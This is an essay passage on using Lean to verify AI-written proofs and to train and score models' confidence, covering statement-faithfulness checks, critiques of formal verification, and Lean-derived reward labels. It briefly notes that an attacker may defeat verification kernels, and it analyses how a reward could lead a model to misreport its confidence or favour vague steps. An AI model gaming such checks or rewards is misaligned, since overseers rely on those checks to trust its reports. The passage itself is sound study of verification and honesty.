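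A list of axioms would not include these hypotheses, so Khaitan and colleagues describe them in each file. An assistant could do the same in one sentence: "Lean has checked this proof assuming a compactness lemma, which I have not formalized."

They also tested whether the formal statements matched the conjectures. One model translated each Lean statement back into literal English, with instructions to preserve any mistakes. A separate model compared this English version with the source and listed the differences. The comparison showed that one statement in an early draft omitted a change of scale between two sets of coordinates. The omission would have made one of the theorem's assumptions impossible to satisfy, making the theorem vacuously true. Another statement was missing part of its conclusion. The team corrected both.

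After the corrections, all 13 Lean statements were judged faithful, including those for the two badly worded conjectures. These two faithfully reproduced wording that was itself wrong, so comparing them with the written questions couldn't expose the problem. Someone still had to know what the intended questions were. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back into English can also be unfaithful. Khaitan and colleagues reduced this risk by separating the translator from the judge, but both were language models.

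### Objections to relying on Lean

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have criticized formal verification for almost fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's October release and raises three objections.

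Someone has to decide what the formal definitions should be, and Lean can't check that decision. One example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the vertices, edges and faces of a solid. Euler had no precise definition of a polyhedron, so his statement didn't exclude a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a hollow inside, for which it is 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle on a definition.

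Buzzard's examples support this objection, and no software removes it. However, *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that, in one release of AI-written results, the statements a human must audit are a small fraction of the checked proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 2% of the imported code, though that is still 5,600 lines, which is a lot to read. In a test of confidence, a step whose truth depends on an unsettled definition should count as open until the model specifies the definition.

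Checking a proof by computer means trusting the kernel, the compiler and the operating system, all of which people wrote. DeMillo and Lipton point to the kernel bugs of summer 2026, when Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. These bugs are good evidence that a proof checked in Lean isn't certain to be correct. A second, independently written kernel makes an undetected error much less likely, but Kumar's demonstration shows that a determined attacker may be able to defeat both.

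Other parts of the objection are weaker. One is that a reader has to trust the language model's reasoning, but the kernel checks the proof object regardless of where it came from. Another is that OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts prove the automated process is fragile. But according to Buzzard, none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so the sign error survived in work that Lean hadn't checked.

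Even a perfect check establishes only that a proof exists. DeMillo and Lipton value proofs because people can learn from them and reuse their ideas, and they argue that an unreadable proof is almost worthless for this purpose. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, replies in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalizing mathematics deepens and records our understanding of it. This is a good defense of formalization by people, but it applies less well to millions of lines of code that a model wrote and nobody has read.

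To score a model's probability for a step, we need only a single bit, verified or not verified. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that a checked proof conveys only a single bit of information therefore has little force against using Lean to test a model's honesty.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts that theorems checked in Lean are true, but calls relying on the check "basically an appeal to authority". He holds that mathematicians don't know a result until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves, and that a certificate is a poor substitute for this skepticism.

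Most people who rely on a Lean check take it on trust, as most journal readers trust the referees, but anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. Buzzard declined to vouch for Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic lent him a machine that could compile it. Mathematicians can also use Lean to test their own proofs. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends formalizing a proof you aren't sure of to see whether the argument fails. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, does this with his own papers and explains how others can.

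Friedman's distinction between believing a theorem and understanding it is still sound. An assistant can respect it by reporting a Lean check as a reason to believe the formal statement, and by saying separately who has read and understood the argument.

### Lean outcomes as training rewards

Lean could also supply the many verdicts that reinforcement learning needs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to train a verifier for prose proofs. A model writes each step in both prose and Lean without seeing whether the Lean version compiles, so its mistakes are its own rather than planted. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and all others as incorrect. A second model tries to discard proofs that failed only for formal reasons. This produced 152,005 labeled steps with no human annotation.

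The verifier then learns to label the prose steps. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps it labels correct) × (share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect) + 0.3 × (1 if its overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only the sixth. It accepts all of the correct steps and catches half of the incorrect ones, so it scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the two fractions are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step the same label usually doesn't score high.

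After this training, a small Qwen model labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model trained on PRM800K's human labels did so for 60.3%. The Lean-trained verifier also scored higher on three of four outside tests, but on ProcessBench it scored 74.9, while the PRM800K-trained verifier scored 83.0.

The labels show the same asymmetry as the open steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The team removed failures that seemed purely formal, but in the two largest groups that remained, Claude still judged 26 of 60 flagged steps sound. A Lean proof is good evidence that a step is valid, but a failed attempt may only mean that the step was hard to formalize.

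We could train a model's stated confidence using the squared-error reward with Lean's results as the outcomes, but the open steps would skew it. In the earlier example, 85 of 100 steps are valid and the model can't tell the steps apart, so a reader needs it to report 85%. If the reward leaves out the open steps, the model does best by reporting 93%, the share of settled steps that Lean proved. If open steps count as invalid, it does best by reporting 70%, the chance that Lean will prove a step.

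Leaving out the open steps would also reward vagueness, because a step like "by standard arguments" would never be scored. Counting them as invalid discourages vagueness, but also discourages good mathematics in subjects that Mathlib doesn't cover.

Having experts grade a random sample of the open steps would remove the bias from the reward. If they grade one open step in five, each graded step should count five times. In the example with 1,000 steps, 30 of the 50 graded steps are valid and would count as 150, so the model would do best by reporting (700 + 150)/1,000, or 85%. Writing vague steps would then be risky too, because an expert could mark them as inadequate. Experts would have to keep grading new samples during training, because the share of valid steps among the open ones will change as the model learns what Lean can settle.
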